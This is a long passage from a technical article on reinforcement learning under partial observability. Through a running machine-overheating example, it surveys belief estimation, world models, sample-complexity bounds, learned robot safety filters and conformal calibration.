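In the shorter deterministic maze, the belief contains at most 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

Training time partly explains these correlations, since two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The comparison between network types is better evidence, because at the same stage of training, the types that received less reward, such as the long short-term memory network in the T-Maze, also encoded less information about the belief. But each result averages only four training runs, and mutual information does not show that the network uses the information when it acts. The maze layout and the direction the agent faces also stay fixed throughout an episode, so the experiments don't test how quickly a network detects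 a regime switch.

A network might also encode a good belief only in situations its own policy leads to. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this by making the agent act partly or entirely at random. The mutual information still increased over training, though it was lower when the actions were more random.

### What the memory drops

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that had no effect on the reward. Each followed a random walk, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step, like the machine's drifting temperature. During training, the network lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the network still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

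Training may therefore discard information about dangers that the reward rarely penalizes. This is an inference, because the variables added in the experiment were harmless. Suppose the designer trains the agent on earnings alone and leaves out the damage, which only a later inspection reveals. Bold operation then always earns more, so the regime is irrelevant to the reward and the light is just another distraction. Training would probably erase whatever the network had learned about heat. If the designer later added a penalty for damage but retrained only the network's final layer, that information might already be gone.

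Including the damage may not be enough if it is rare. The expected damage of 3 per bold step in a hot machine could come from a loss of 300 with probability 0.01. About ten such losses would occur in 6,000 steps of bold operation, and they would be the agent's only evidence that frequent warnings matter. The agent would incur fewer of them as it became more cautious.

One remedy, suggested by Lambrechts and colleagues, is to add a second training objective that directly rewards the network for mutual information with the belief, when the designer can compute the belief during training. Another remedy is to build the form of a belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does this with RWKV, a recurrent architecture, by dividing the internal state into an estimate and its uncertainty. The policy and the value function use both parts.

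Separating the risk estimate from its uncertainty should help most when signal quality varies. For the two-regime machine, a single probability already expresses both. If training rewards only good actions, the part of the network labeled "uncertainty" may not match how often the estimate is wrong.

### A model trained to predict

A world model is a network that compresses past observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change with the agent's actions. Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to the recorded next observations, and often to the rewards too. The agent can then learn a policy that takes the internal state as input, or plan using futures the model predicts.

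Predicting the next signal well requires something like a belief, because the signal's probability depends on the hidden variable. If *q* is the predicted belief that the machine is hot, the light will show with probability 0.2 + 0.3*q*. One can therefore calculate the belief from a perfect forecast, so a forecast of 0.29 means a belief of 0.3.

Predictive coding trains a network to predict its inputs, so unlike training on reward, it works even if the reward doesn't penalize exposure to the danger. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applies it to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The paper reports that with predictive coding, the agent formed an interpretable representation of the Bayes-optimal belief.

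However, tracking a hidden danger sometimes improves predictions only slightly. A forecaster that always gives the light a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 0.562 nats per step. Even perfect knowledge of the regime would reduce this by only 0.030 nats, or about 5%. If the agent also had a camera, a world model of limited size might reduce its loss more by predicting shadows on the wall than by tracking the regime. And if the danger leaves no trace in the signals, representing it would not improve the model's predictions at all.

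A predictive state representation describes the situation by the probabilities of observable outcomes instead of hidden states. For the machine, one such outcome is that the light comes on both times when the agent waits two steps. An agent can learn this representation from the correlations between past and future signals. In the machine, the probability of a warning is 0.30 right after another warning, compared with 0.25 over the long run. If the machine had no regimes and its lights were independent, these two probabilities would be equal.

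*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) points out that one can't directly recover the transition and observation probabilities from such a representation. The agent can predict signals, but the designer can't look up how long hot spells last or how often the light shows during them. The paper's method instead learns an explicit POMDP from a record of random exploration. It combines evidence from several actions, so two states don't have to look different under every action. An explicit model is easier to inspect, but random exploration may be unacceptable where mistakes cause damage.

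### Access to the hidden variable during training

In a simulator, the designer knows the hidden variable and can use it for training even though the agent won't have it later. A common method is to train a teacher that sees the hidden variable, then train a student to imitate the teacher from signals alone.

The student learns something like a belief. In the machine example, the teacher is the oracle, which acts cautiously only when the machine is hot. A student trained to predict the teacher's next action therefore learns to give cautious actions exactly the probability that the machine is hot.

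If the student acts on this prediction by choosing the teacher's most likely action, it will turn cautious only when its belief exceeds 0.5, although it should do so at 0.2. The teacher never faces uncertainty, so the student can't learn from it how to act under uncertainty.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) shows that this problem fades when each signal nearly identifies the hidden state and that state changes deterministically. The student's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, then shrinks exponentially as signals arrive. The proof relies on deterministic changes because random ones can create new uncertainty at every step. The machine switches at random and its light is a weak signal, so a student trained on it will always be uncertain after a switch.

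For the machine, using the hidden variable as a label is safer. The designer can train a network to estimate the probability of "hot", then choose the action separately by comparing that estimate with the threshold of 0.2. If the training rewards accurate probabilities, the best possible output is the exact belief for the simulator. That belief may still be wrong for the real machine if the simulator's probabilities are wrong.

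Labels for the hidden regime are useful even if they arrive late. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where one of *M* regimes is chosen at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. The agent can't see the regime while it acts. If it learns the regime after each episode, it can sort its experience by regime and estimate each one separately. Its total loss compared with a planner that knows the model then grows with the square root of the number of actions, so its average loss per action approaches zero.

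In the paper's simulations with seven regimes, the agent that was given the labels reached the optimal policy. An agent that had to infer the labels also reached it when it started from a good model, but settled on a worse policy when it started from a random one. Inspecting the cool-or-hot machine could provide such labels if the inspector could tell from the damage when the machine had been hot.

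### Learning what causes an irreversible change

Sometimes an agent can learn the rule that determines the hidden variable instead of estimating the variable from noisy signals. In the tasks of Corazza and colleagues, the regime changes permanently once the agent's actions have produced a certain pattern of events. An agent that knows the pattern can work out the current regime with certainty from its history.

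The method represents the suspected pattern as a finite automaton, a few states with rules for moving between them after each event. The first automaton has one state and predicts that the change never happens. After each episode, the method compares the automaton's predictions with markers, events that can occur in only one regime. In the gene therapy task, symptoms can get worse only before the change, and they can improve without medicine only after it. If a marker contradicts the automaton, a logic solver finds the smallest automaton that agrees with all the contradicting markers collected so far. Meanwhile, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning with the automaton's current state as an additional input.

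Corazza and colleagues prove that this process eventually finds the correct pattern and the best policy, under fairly strong assumptions. The designer has to know the markers in advance, and a marker must never appear in the wrong regime. For every wrong automaton, there must be a possible episode that contradicts it. The agent has to keep exploring, and episodes must be long enough for a contradiction to appear. A sufficient length is the number of visible states times the square of the number of states in the correct automaton.

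In both tasks, all 50 training runs found an automaton that correctly identified the regime throughout every possible episode. They needed an average of 2.2 revisions for gene therapy and 4.6 for traffic. The last revision came within the first 80,000 of 500,000 training steps in gene therapy and within 29,000 in traffic. At the end of training, the agent caused the traffic congestion in only 2.8% of test episodes. But every traffic run first went through a period in which its policy caused the congestion in most episodes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. It took until step 165,000 for this period to end in all runs.

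This method would not work for the cool-or-hot machine. The machine heats up whatever the agent does, and its light is not a marker, because warnings and dark steps occur in both regimes. The method is better suited to dangers that the agent triggers and that sometimes leave unmistakable evidence.

### How much experience learning requires

No learning method can succeed in every POMDP with a reasonable amount of experience. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, explain the standard counterexample, a combination lock with a good and a bad hidden state. The agent starts in the good state, and a wrong action at any step moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Both states produce the same signals until the end, when only the good state gives a reward. The agent can't tell when it has part of the combination right,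 so it has to try whole sequences. With two actions to choose from at each of 19 steps, there are 524,288 possible sequences.

The lock is hard because its signals carry no information about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with the weakly revealing condition, which requires different mixtures of hidden states to produce measurably different signals. The smallest singular value of the matrix of signal probabilities must be at least some positive number *α*. For the machine, that singular value is about 0.29. The condition is very similar to the observability condition of Golowich and colleagues, under which a filter's starting belief has less and less effect on its later estimates.

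Under this condition, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model that predicts the highest reward and follows that model's best policy for an episode. If the prediction was too high, the new data tends to rule the model out. This guarantee covers the amount of data but not computing time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, as are all existing algorithms for large classes of POMDPs.

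When there are more hidden states than possible signals, a version of the condition for several signals in a row is needed. With the warm regime added to the machine as before, the agent needs two signals in a row to distinguish "warm" from an even mixture of "cool" and "hot". Ignoring switches, two warnings in a row have a probability of about 0.12 in the warm regime and 0.145 in the mixture. But if the agent has to try particular action sequences to get informative signals, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the length of those sequences.

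*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much data learning can require even when the revealing condition holds. In its construction, the agent first moves through a visible tree. Only one choice of branch, time and action gives it a small chance of entering the good state of a combination lock, and all others lead to the bad state.

Inside the lock, the agent can take a revealing action, which gives it one informative signal but forfeits the reward. All values of this signal are equally likely in the bad state, while in the good state their probabilities are slightly uneven in an unknown way. Detecting such a small difference takes many samples, and the agent has to repeat the test for every possible entrance.

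The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/(*α*²*ε*²), where *ε* is the acceptable loss of reward. The proof uses at least five hidden states and very small values of *α*, so it does not strictly apply to the machine, but it suggests how sensitive learning is to weak signals. If the light came on 35% of the time in a hot machine instead of 50%, *α* would fall by just over half, from 0.29 to 0.14, and a requirement that scaled this way would more than quadruple.

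The construction also shows that when the actions that reveal the state differ from those that earn the reward, the total loss over *T* episodes must grow at least as fast as *T*^(2/3), unless the agent tries an exponential number of sequences. When every step reveals something regardless of the action, a loss of order √*T* is possible. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, these rates give losses of 10,000 and 1,000. The machine is in the easier class because its light works the same way under bold and cautious operation.

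In another lower bound, Kwon and colleagues prove that learning can require on the order of (*SA*/*M*)^*M* episodes, for *S* visible states, *A* actions and *M* possible regimes, one of which holds throughout each episode. In their construction, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and only in one regime. At each step, the correct action leads to a dead end in one regime and a wrong action leads to a dead end in another, so exactly one more regime reaches its dead end whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't know which regime it is in, every wrong sequence produces the same distribution of observations, and a failed attempt rules out only that sequence.

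With 100 states and 2 actions, the formula gives about 10,000 episodes for two regimes and 10 trillion for ten. The bound is therefore much less restrictive for a danger with only two regimes. Kwon and colleagues also prove that when each regime is deterministic, the required number of episodes grows exponentially only with the number of regimes, not with episode length. They leave open whether this is true for random regimes.

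*A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) studies the setting closest to the machine. A hidden state switches at random, independently of the agent's actions, and the agent sees a signal before each action. The agent doesn't know the switching probabilities, the signal probabilities or the rewards. Li and Stoltz compare the agent with a benchmark that is given all of these and computes the correct belief from the signals, but does not see the hidden state.

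In a simplified version, where the expected reward depends on the belief instead of the actual state, they prove that the total loss over *T* steps is at most of order *T*^(3/4). The bound would be of order √*T* if the agent knew the correct belief, so the difference comes entirely from having to estimate it. When the reward depends on the actual state, as in the machine, the bound rises to *T*^(7/8). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the bounds on average loss per step are 0.001 with a known belief, 0.03 in the simplified version and 0.18 in the full one. A better algorithm or proof might lower these bounds.

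The full version is harder because each reward is also evidence about the hidden state, and which reward the agent sees depends on its earlier choices. Li and Stoltz limit this dependence by updating the reward estimates only periodically. The machine's agent sees no damage during operation, so it can't infer the regime from its rewards. This avoids the complication, but the agent also can't learn how much damage bold operation does to a hot machine until someone inspects it.

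## Testing whether the signals reveal the danger

Before choosing a filter or training a network, a designer should check whether the signals contain enough information about the danger. No estimator can recover information that the sensors never collected, however much data or computing power it uses.

In the machine example, suppose a wiring fault made the light come on with probability 0.2 in both regimes. Each signal would then be equally likely whether the machine was hot or cool, so it would leave the log-odds unchanged. The information rate would be zero and the detection delay infinite. A correct belief would stay at 1/6, and no agent could earn more than the 0.5 per step from always operating boldly.

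### Hidden states that look the same

Two hidden states are indistinguishable if every sequence of actions produces the same signals from both, with the same probabilities. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) contrast this with a weaker condition, which requires the signals to match only under the policy the agent uses. An action outside that policy might still produce different signals, so recordings of the agent's usual behaviour can't establish that two states are indistinguishable.

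Two states that give the same signals at one step may still be distinguishable, because they may lead to different signals later. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) shows that repeated readings of the same state don't help tell such states apart. The agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' example used later signals to work out which of three identical-looking squares it was probably on.

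That agent knew how its moves worked, but an agent that has to learn the model is worse off. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves that if two hidden states may share the same signal probabilities, no method is guaranteed to recover the model, even when longer sequences of signals distinguish the states. It stresses that some individual models of this kind may still be recoverable. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* constructs two different models, each with three hidden states, that predict the same observations whatever the agent does. An agent could therefore predict every signal as well as possible and still be wrong about how often it enters the dangerous state.

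In another example from Mootz and his co-authors, good forecasts give no protection. A cart balances a pole on a track and can run off the end, but the controller's internal state contains only the pole's angle and speed of rotation. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle, but one cart started at rest in the middle of the track and the other started 1.5 metres off centre and already moving. The controller's internal state was identical throughout both runs, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. Monitoring prediction errors would not have helped, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is.

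A hidden quantity is less serious if it can do only limited harm. In one of Mootz and colleagues' examples, the filter calculates a safety margin of 0.5 and the hidden part of the state can reduce it by at most 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. Their impossibility result requires a hidden quantity that never affects the signals, grows without limit and makes the situation ever more dangerous as it grows.

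### How much sensing the task needs

Some tasks need very little information. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, give the example of a drone that can fly well with an extremely noisy depth sensor because one fixed sequence of actions always avoids the obstacles.

They turn this into an upper bound on the reward of any policy, however it was designed or trained. The bound for a single decision uses the best average reward *q* that an agent can earn without a sensor, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also uses the mutual information *I* between the signal and the hidden state, measured in nats. No policy can earn more than the largest *p* for which

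*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] ≤ *I*.

If *I* is zero, *p* must equal *q*, so the agent can't beat the best blind policy. For the machine, the blind policy's 0.5 per step becomes *q* = 0.833 on the rescaled range, and one signal from the light provides 0.030 nats. The largest possible *p* is then about 0.917, or 0.75 per step on the original scale. The bound is loose, since the best memoryless agent earns 0.6, but it still limits any network that reads only the newest signal to about 0.75, well below the oracle's 0.9.

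### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways signals can fall short. In an estimation gap, the signals don't reveal whether the situation is unsafe now, as with the machine with the faulty light. In a prediction gap, the agent can see a failure once it happens but can't foresee it. This would be the case if overheating eventually broke a part with a loud bang, without warning.

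A model can also omit a quantity entirely, which is different from being uncertain about it. If the designer of a Kalman filter includes temperature in the model, a poor sensor leads to a temperature estimate with high variance, and the agent can respond with caution. A world model learns its own internal state, and the designer usually doesn't specify what that state contains. If nothing in it corresponds to temperature, the agent has no uncertainty about temperature to act on, and it may be confident and wrong.

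### A filter that avoids seeing the failure

Kim and his co-authors tested these gaps on safety filters, which are run-time checks that replace proposed actions judged unsafe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had earlier built safety filters inside a world model so that a robot could avoid failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

Such a filter starts with a classifier that assigns each internal state *z* a score *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative if the state is unsafe. The filter then needs to know whether a failure is still avoidable. It learns a value *V* that satisfies

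*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*)*ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*z*), max E[*V*(next *z*)]},

where the maximum is over actions, E is the average over the world model's predictions and *γ* is slightly below 1. The minimum makes the value depend on the worst moment ahead, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid it. The action that achieves the maximum is the fallback. When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next internal state, and the fallback takes over if the value there is too low.

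In the main experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to keep the wax's average temperature below about 77°C. The arm's ordinary policy kept the pan there, so the filter had to lift it. The researchers trained the world models on 180 recordings of a person operating the arm, and used an infrared camera to label the failures automatically. One filter received only colour images, in which heat becomes visible once some of the wax has melted, typically about when the failure occurs. The other also received the infrared images.

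The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter with colour images alone lifted it in 3 of 20 and left it on the hot plate in the other 17. The 95% confidence intervals for the lifting rates are 80–100% and 4–39%, so the difference is clear despite the small number of trials. The researchers report the best-performing version of each filter saved during training, which makes the colour-only filter's failure more convincing.

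A simulation shows how this behaviour can arise. A vehicle starts cool and at rest on a hot plate and has to leave before it burns, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. In the colour-only world model, leaving therefore leads to a visible failure. The filter trained on this model kept the vehicle on the plate, so the failure still happened but did not appear in the image. With infrared, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

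### Measuring what the images reveal

A designer would prefer to find such a problem before putting a pan on the heat. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*, which is safe or unsafe:

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term is hard to calculate for images, so they train a simple classifier to output the probability of each label. They then measure its cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the correct label. The cross-entropy equals *H*(*Y* | *X*) plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. This divergence is never negative, so

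*I*(*Y*; *X*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − cross-entropy.

Dividing by *H*(*Y*) gives a score of 1 if the observation settles the label and 0 if the classifier finds nothing useful in it.

| Observation | Normalised information, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Normalised information, wax | Accuracy, wax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.182 | 0.864 | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 | 0.801 | 0.969 |
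| Both | 0.903 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.979 |

Accuracy can be high simply because one label is much more common, so the colour images' accuracy of 0.870 for the wax, only slightly below infrared's, can be misleading. In the machine example, an agent that always answers "cool" is right on 83% of steps. Using the newest light signal doesn't improve its accuracy, since "cool" is the more probable answer whether the light is on or dark. The light still helps a little, and normalised information reflects this, with a value of 0.07 for the light and zero for the constant answer.

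The score is only a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the information is missing. The classifier may be too weak to extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains a lot of information about the sender's plans but is useless to a reader without the computing power to break the code. The simulation results show a small sign of this error, since infrared alone scored 0.909 and both cameras together scored 0.903, even though adding a camera can't reduce the information available.

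*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information computed from *N* samples can't exceed roughly ln *N*. This hardly matters for a label with two values, because the mutual information is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The small test set is a bigger limitation. For the wax, the researchers trained the classifier on 32 recordings, calibrated it on 4 and tested it on 4. Neighbouring images in a recording are very similar, so the results are based on far fewer independent cases than images.

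The test as described also uses one observation at a time, which would give a misleading result for the machine. One light signal removes 7% of the uncertainty about the regime, but 20 signals from the same spell remove about 73%. If the agent has a memory, the designer should therefore give the classifier a sequence of recent signals and actions before concluding that the sensors are inadequate.

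### Lost by the sensor or by the encoder

If a world model's internal state contains too little information about the danger, either the sensor never captured that information or the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the observation, discarded it. Fixing the first problem requires a new sensor, while fixing the second requires only different training.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use pairs of scenes to separate the two. In their simulated maze, a planner steers a ball around a block. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, speed and proposed action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. The block is visible in the camera image, so if the encoder gives both scenes almost the same internal state, it has lost the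 information about where the block is.

The test compared three encoders on 600 pairs, each with a safe action and a dangerous one. The first encoder learned only to model how the scene changes, the second also learned to predict the safety labels, and the third was a separate network trained on the safety labels alone. A filter using the first encoder never accepted the safe action while refusing the dangerous one. With the second encoder it did so for 10% of pairs, and with the third for 86%. So, at least in this maze, adding safety labels to a world model's training does not guarantee that the model will keep the relevant information.

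Testing with pairs requires a simulator in which the designer can move the hidden danger. For ordinary recordings, Mootz and colleagues group similar internal states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe cases that are in a cell with at least one unsafe case. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions has to refuse at least this share of the safe ones. The overlap was 96–97% for the first encoder, 94–96% for the second and 44–46% for the third. These values depend on the cell size, but the third encoder was clearly best at every size they tried. A practical filter can distinguish between cases in the same cell, so the overlap is better for comparing encoders than for predicting how often a filter will refuse actions.

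### Infrared during training only

An infrared camera on every robot would supply the information about the wax that colour images lack, but Kim and his co-authors also tried a cheaper remedy. They trained a world model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The infrared camera is then needed only to collect the training data.

The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, the same as the filter with access to infrared. But its image encoder's normalised information score was still 0.15, about the same as the ordinary colour-only model's. This is expected, since extra training can't add temperature information to a colour image.

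The robot could still learn to lift the pan, because lifting it lowers the risk of overheating at any temperature. It was much worse at judging when to lift it. The researchers measured the infrared brightness of the wax when each filter intervened, on a scale where 0.75 counted as failure.

| Filter | Share of trials with a lift | Brightness at intervention (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
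| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour, with infrared in training | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The filter with infrared intervened only when the wax was nearly too hot. The filter that had infrared only in training usually intervened earlier, at widely varying temperatures. Intervening early had no penalty in this test because the robot had no other task and lifting the pan was always the right response. A filter that always lifted the pan immediately would also have scored 100%, but in a kitchen it would prevent the wax from ever melting. The remedy is most useful when one response is safe in every regime and using it too early does little harm.

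### A bottle that might be empty

The second experiment was about a prediction gap. A robot held an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and its ordinary policy tilted the bottle as if to pour. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. A camera can detect rice on the table but not inside the bottle. A touch sensor in the gripper can help because a full bottle is heavier.

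For each proposed sequence of actions, a world model predicted the next frames and the probability of a spill in each. If the highest of these probabilities was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first half of the sequence and planned again. Otherwise it stopped moving. The image-only model could recognise a spill, but for many action sequences that led to one, it predicted a lower probability than the model with touch did.

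Overall scores would not have revealed this problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the image-only model scored 0.988 for predicting safety over 16 steps and the model with touch scored 0.991. In the few cases where the two disagreed, the model with touch was right three times out of four.

### Conformal calibration

Kim and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out cases to set a threshold with a stated error rate. The image-only model often failed to predict spills, so a threshold chosen without checking its predictions could have missed many spills.

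The researchers let the robot spill rice 50 times and recorded the highest spill probability the model had predicted each time. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. With *n* calibration cases and a target *α*, the method rounds *α*(*n* + 1) down to *k* and uses the *k*-th smallest recorded probability as the threshold. Here 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, so the threshold is the sixth smallest.

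The proof is by counting. If a new spill is like the 50 old ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The filter wrongly accepts the new spill only if it ranks among the lowest six, which has a probability of at most 6/51, or 11.8%. The proof does not require the model's predictions to be good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the results are then useless.

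The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the image-only model, so the image-only model had to stop the robot whenever it estimated at least a 2% chance of a spill. The researchers then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Filter | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 14% | 18% |
| Images and touch | 14% | 60% |

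The results for full bottles are consistent with both filters meeting the target, though with only 50 runs, 14% has a 95% confidence interval of 6–27%. But the image-only filter allowed almost the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty. A filter without camera input that approved one proposal in seven at random would have done about as well. Calibration made the image-only filter safer by making it refuse most pours, but could not make up for the missing information about what was in the bottle.

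The machine shows the same trade-off. Suppose the agent may operate boldly in at most 12% of hot cases. If it uses only the newest signal, it can never be bold, because the light is dark on half of all hot steps. It then earns 0.4 per step instead of 0.6. If it counts warnings over 20 steps within one regime, it can be bold after six or fewer warnings. It is then bold in 6% of hot cases and 91% of cool ones.

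### What the guarantee leaves out

The 11.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 spills that the researchers might have collected. As *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains, the true error rate is fixed once they have chosen a set, and may be higher or lower than this average. Across sets of 50 cases, the standard deviation of the true error rate for this target is about 4.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it would be about 1 point.

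A filter can meet its overall target and still fail badly on one kind of danger. In the maze, Mootz and his co-authors set each of three filters to accept 2% of unsafe actions, and all three met that target to within sampling error. But the filter whose encoder had left out the block accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate safety encoder. Its overall rate stayed low because most unsafe actions led to a wall, which it could detect from the ball's position. It also rejected 30% of safe actions, nearly twice as many as the filter with the separate encoder.

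The most demanding condition is exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy it, but successive steps of the machine don't, because a hot step usually follows another hot step. A designer should therefore treat a whole spell or run as one case. Kim and his co-authors did this by using one score from each spill.

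Exchangeability can fail once the robot is used outside the laboratory. A different bottle, a new camera position or an updated policy may produce spills that the model rates as even less likely than those in the calibration set. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that filters of this kind can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. The maze filters have a related weakness because they were calibrated on random actions, while the planner chooses its actions deliberately. Kim and his co-authors acknowledge that they knew what was hidden in their controlled experiments, and that such gaps are harder to recognise in more complex environments.

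One response is to keep adjusting the filter while the robot works. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted internal state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses the errors to build a set of plausible states and judges safety by the worst of them. This should help when the world model starts to predict badly, for example because the robot has entered unfamiliar surroundings. It would not have protected the cart on the track, because the cart's hidden position caused no prediction error.

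## How the agent's own actions change what it can learn

So far, the machine's warning light has worked the same way under bold and cautious operation. In real machines, the signal often depends on how the machine is run, because a low load can hide a fault that a heavy load would expose. Suppose that under cautious operation a hot machine shows the light with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, and that everything else stays the same.

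| | Bold operation | Cautious operation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the light, cool machine | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the light, hot machine | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Information rate, hot machine (nats per step) | 0.223 | 0.0074 |
| Information rate, cool machine (nats per step) | 0.193 | 0.0070 |

The information rate now depends on the agent's policy. In a hot machine, evidence arrives about 30 times more slowly when the agent acts cautiously, and the minimum detection delay grows by the same factor.

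This mainly makes it harder for the agent to detect that the machine has cooled. It hardly affects how the agent detects heat, because the agent is usually running the machine boldly when the heat begins. Suppose the agent's belief in "hot" is 0.9 when the machine cools. The log-odds must fall by 3.58 for the belief to reach 0.2, where bold operation becomes worthwhile again. Bold operation would provide that evidence in about 19 steps. A cautious agent would need about 250 steps, or half an average cool spell, if it relied on the switching model alone, and roughly 120 on average if it also used the faint evidence from the light.

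For the same reason, false alarms now lose the agent more reward. With the original light, a belief that had wrongly risen to 0.3 fell back below 0.2 in about four steps. Now it takes about 35. Each cautious step in a cool machine gives up 0.6 in reward, so a typical false alarm loses about 21 instead of 2 or 3.

### What a bold probe costs

The agent can shorten the wait by running the machine boldly for a few steps and watching the light. At a belief of *p*, a bold step earns 1 − 3*p* on average and a cautious one earns 0.4, so each bold step lowers the expected reward by 3*p* − 0.6. The reduction is 2.1 at a belief of 0.9 and 0.9 at a belief of 0.5.

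Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is hot and probes for up to ten steps. If we ignore switches during the probe, the belief ends below 0.2 when the warning light shows at most twice, which happens 68% of the time in a cool machine and 5% of the time in a hot one. The agent can stop at the third warning, because the belief can then no longer end below 0.2. Stopping there lowers the expected cost from 9 to about 4.

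The machine is cool and the probe succeeds with probability 0.34. The agent then returns to bold operation about 65 steps earlier than if it had stayed cautious and watched the faint light, which gains it about 39. The average gain is therefore about 13, three times the loss from probing. In about 3% of probes, the light wrongly indicates that a hot machine is cool, but this adds less than 1 to the average loss.

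At a belief of 0.9, the same kind of probe is not worthwhile. It would take ten dark steps in a row to bring the belief below 0.2, and the chance that the machine is cool and the light stays dark that long is about 1%. Even if the agent stops at the first warning, the probe loses about 4 and gains less than 1. The agent does better if it waits about 65 steps, until the switching model has lowered its belief to 0.5, and then probes. If the probe fails, the agent can wait and try again.

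These figures compare one probe with no probe, so they don't give the best schedule. But they show that the agent should sometimes take a bold step when its belief is above 0.2, because the step brings information as well as reward. This conclusion holds only if average loss is the right criterion. If one bold step could destroy a hot machine, a probe with a low average loss could still be unacceptable.

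### The trade-off between reward and detection

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) studies this conflict in an environment that changes once, at an unknown time. An agent could follow the best policy for the old regime until a change detector raises an alarm, then switch to the best policy for the new regime. However good the detector is, the alarm will come late if the old policy produces very little evidence of the change.

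Their remedy compares the detector's statistic with two thresholds, *B* and a higher one, *A*. Below *B*, the agent follows the best policy for the old regime. Between *B* and *A*, it suspects a change and takes the most informative action, the one whose outcome distributions under the two regimes have the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence. Above *A*, it switches permanently to the best policy for the new regime.

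The method was tested on a simulated warehouse that orders stock each period without knowing what customers will demand. At a hidden time, demand changes from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution with a higher mean. The table gives the average total discounted cost over 1,000 runs, where lower is better.

| Capacity | Cost per lost sale | Oracle | One threshold | Two thresholds | Approximate POMDP planner |
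|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 |

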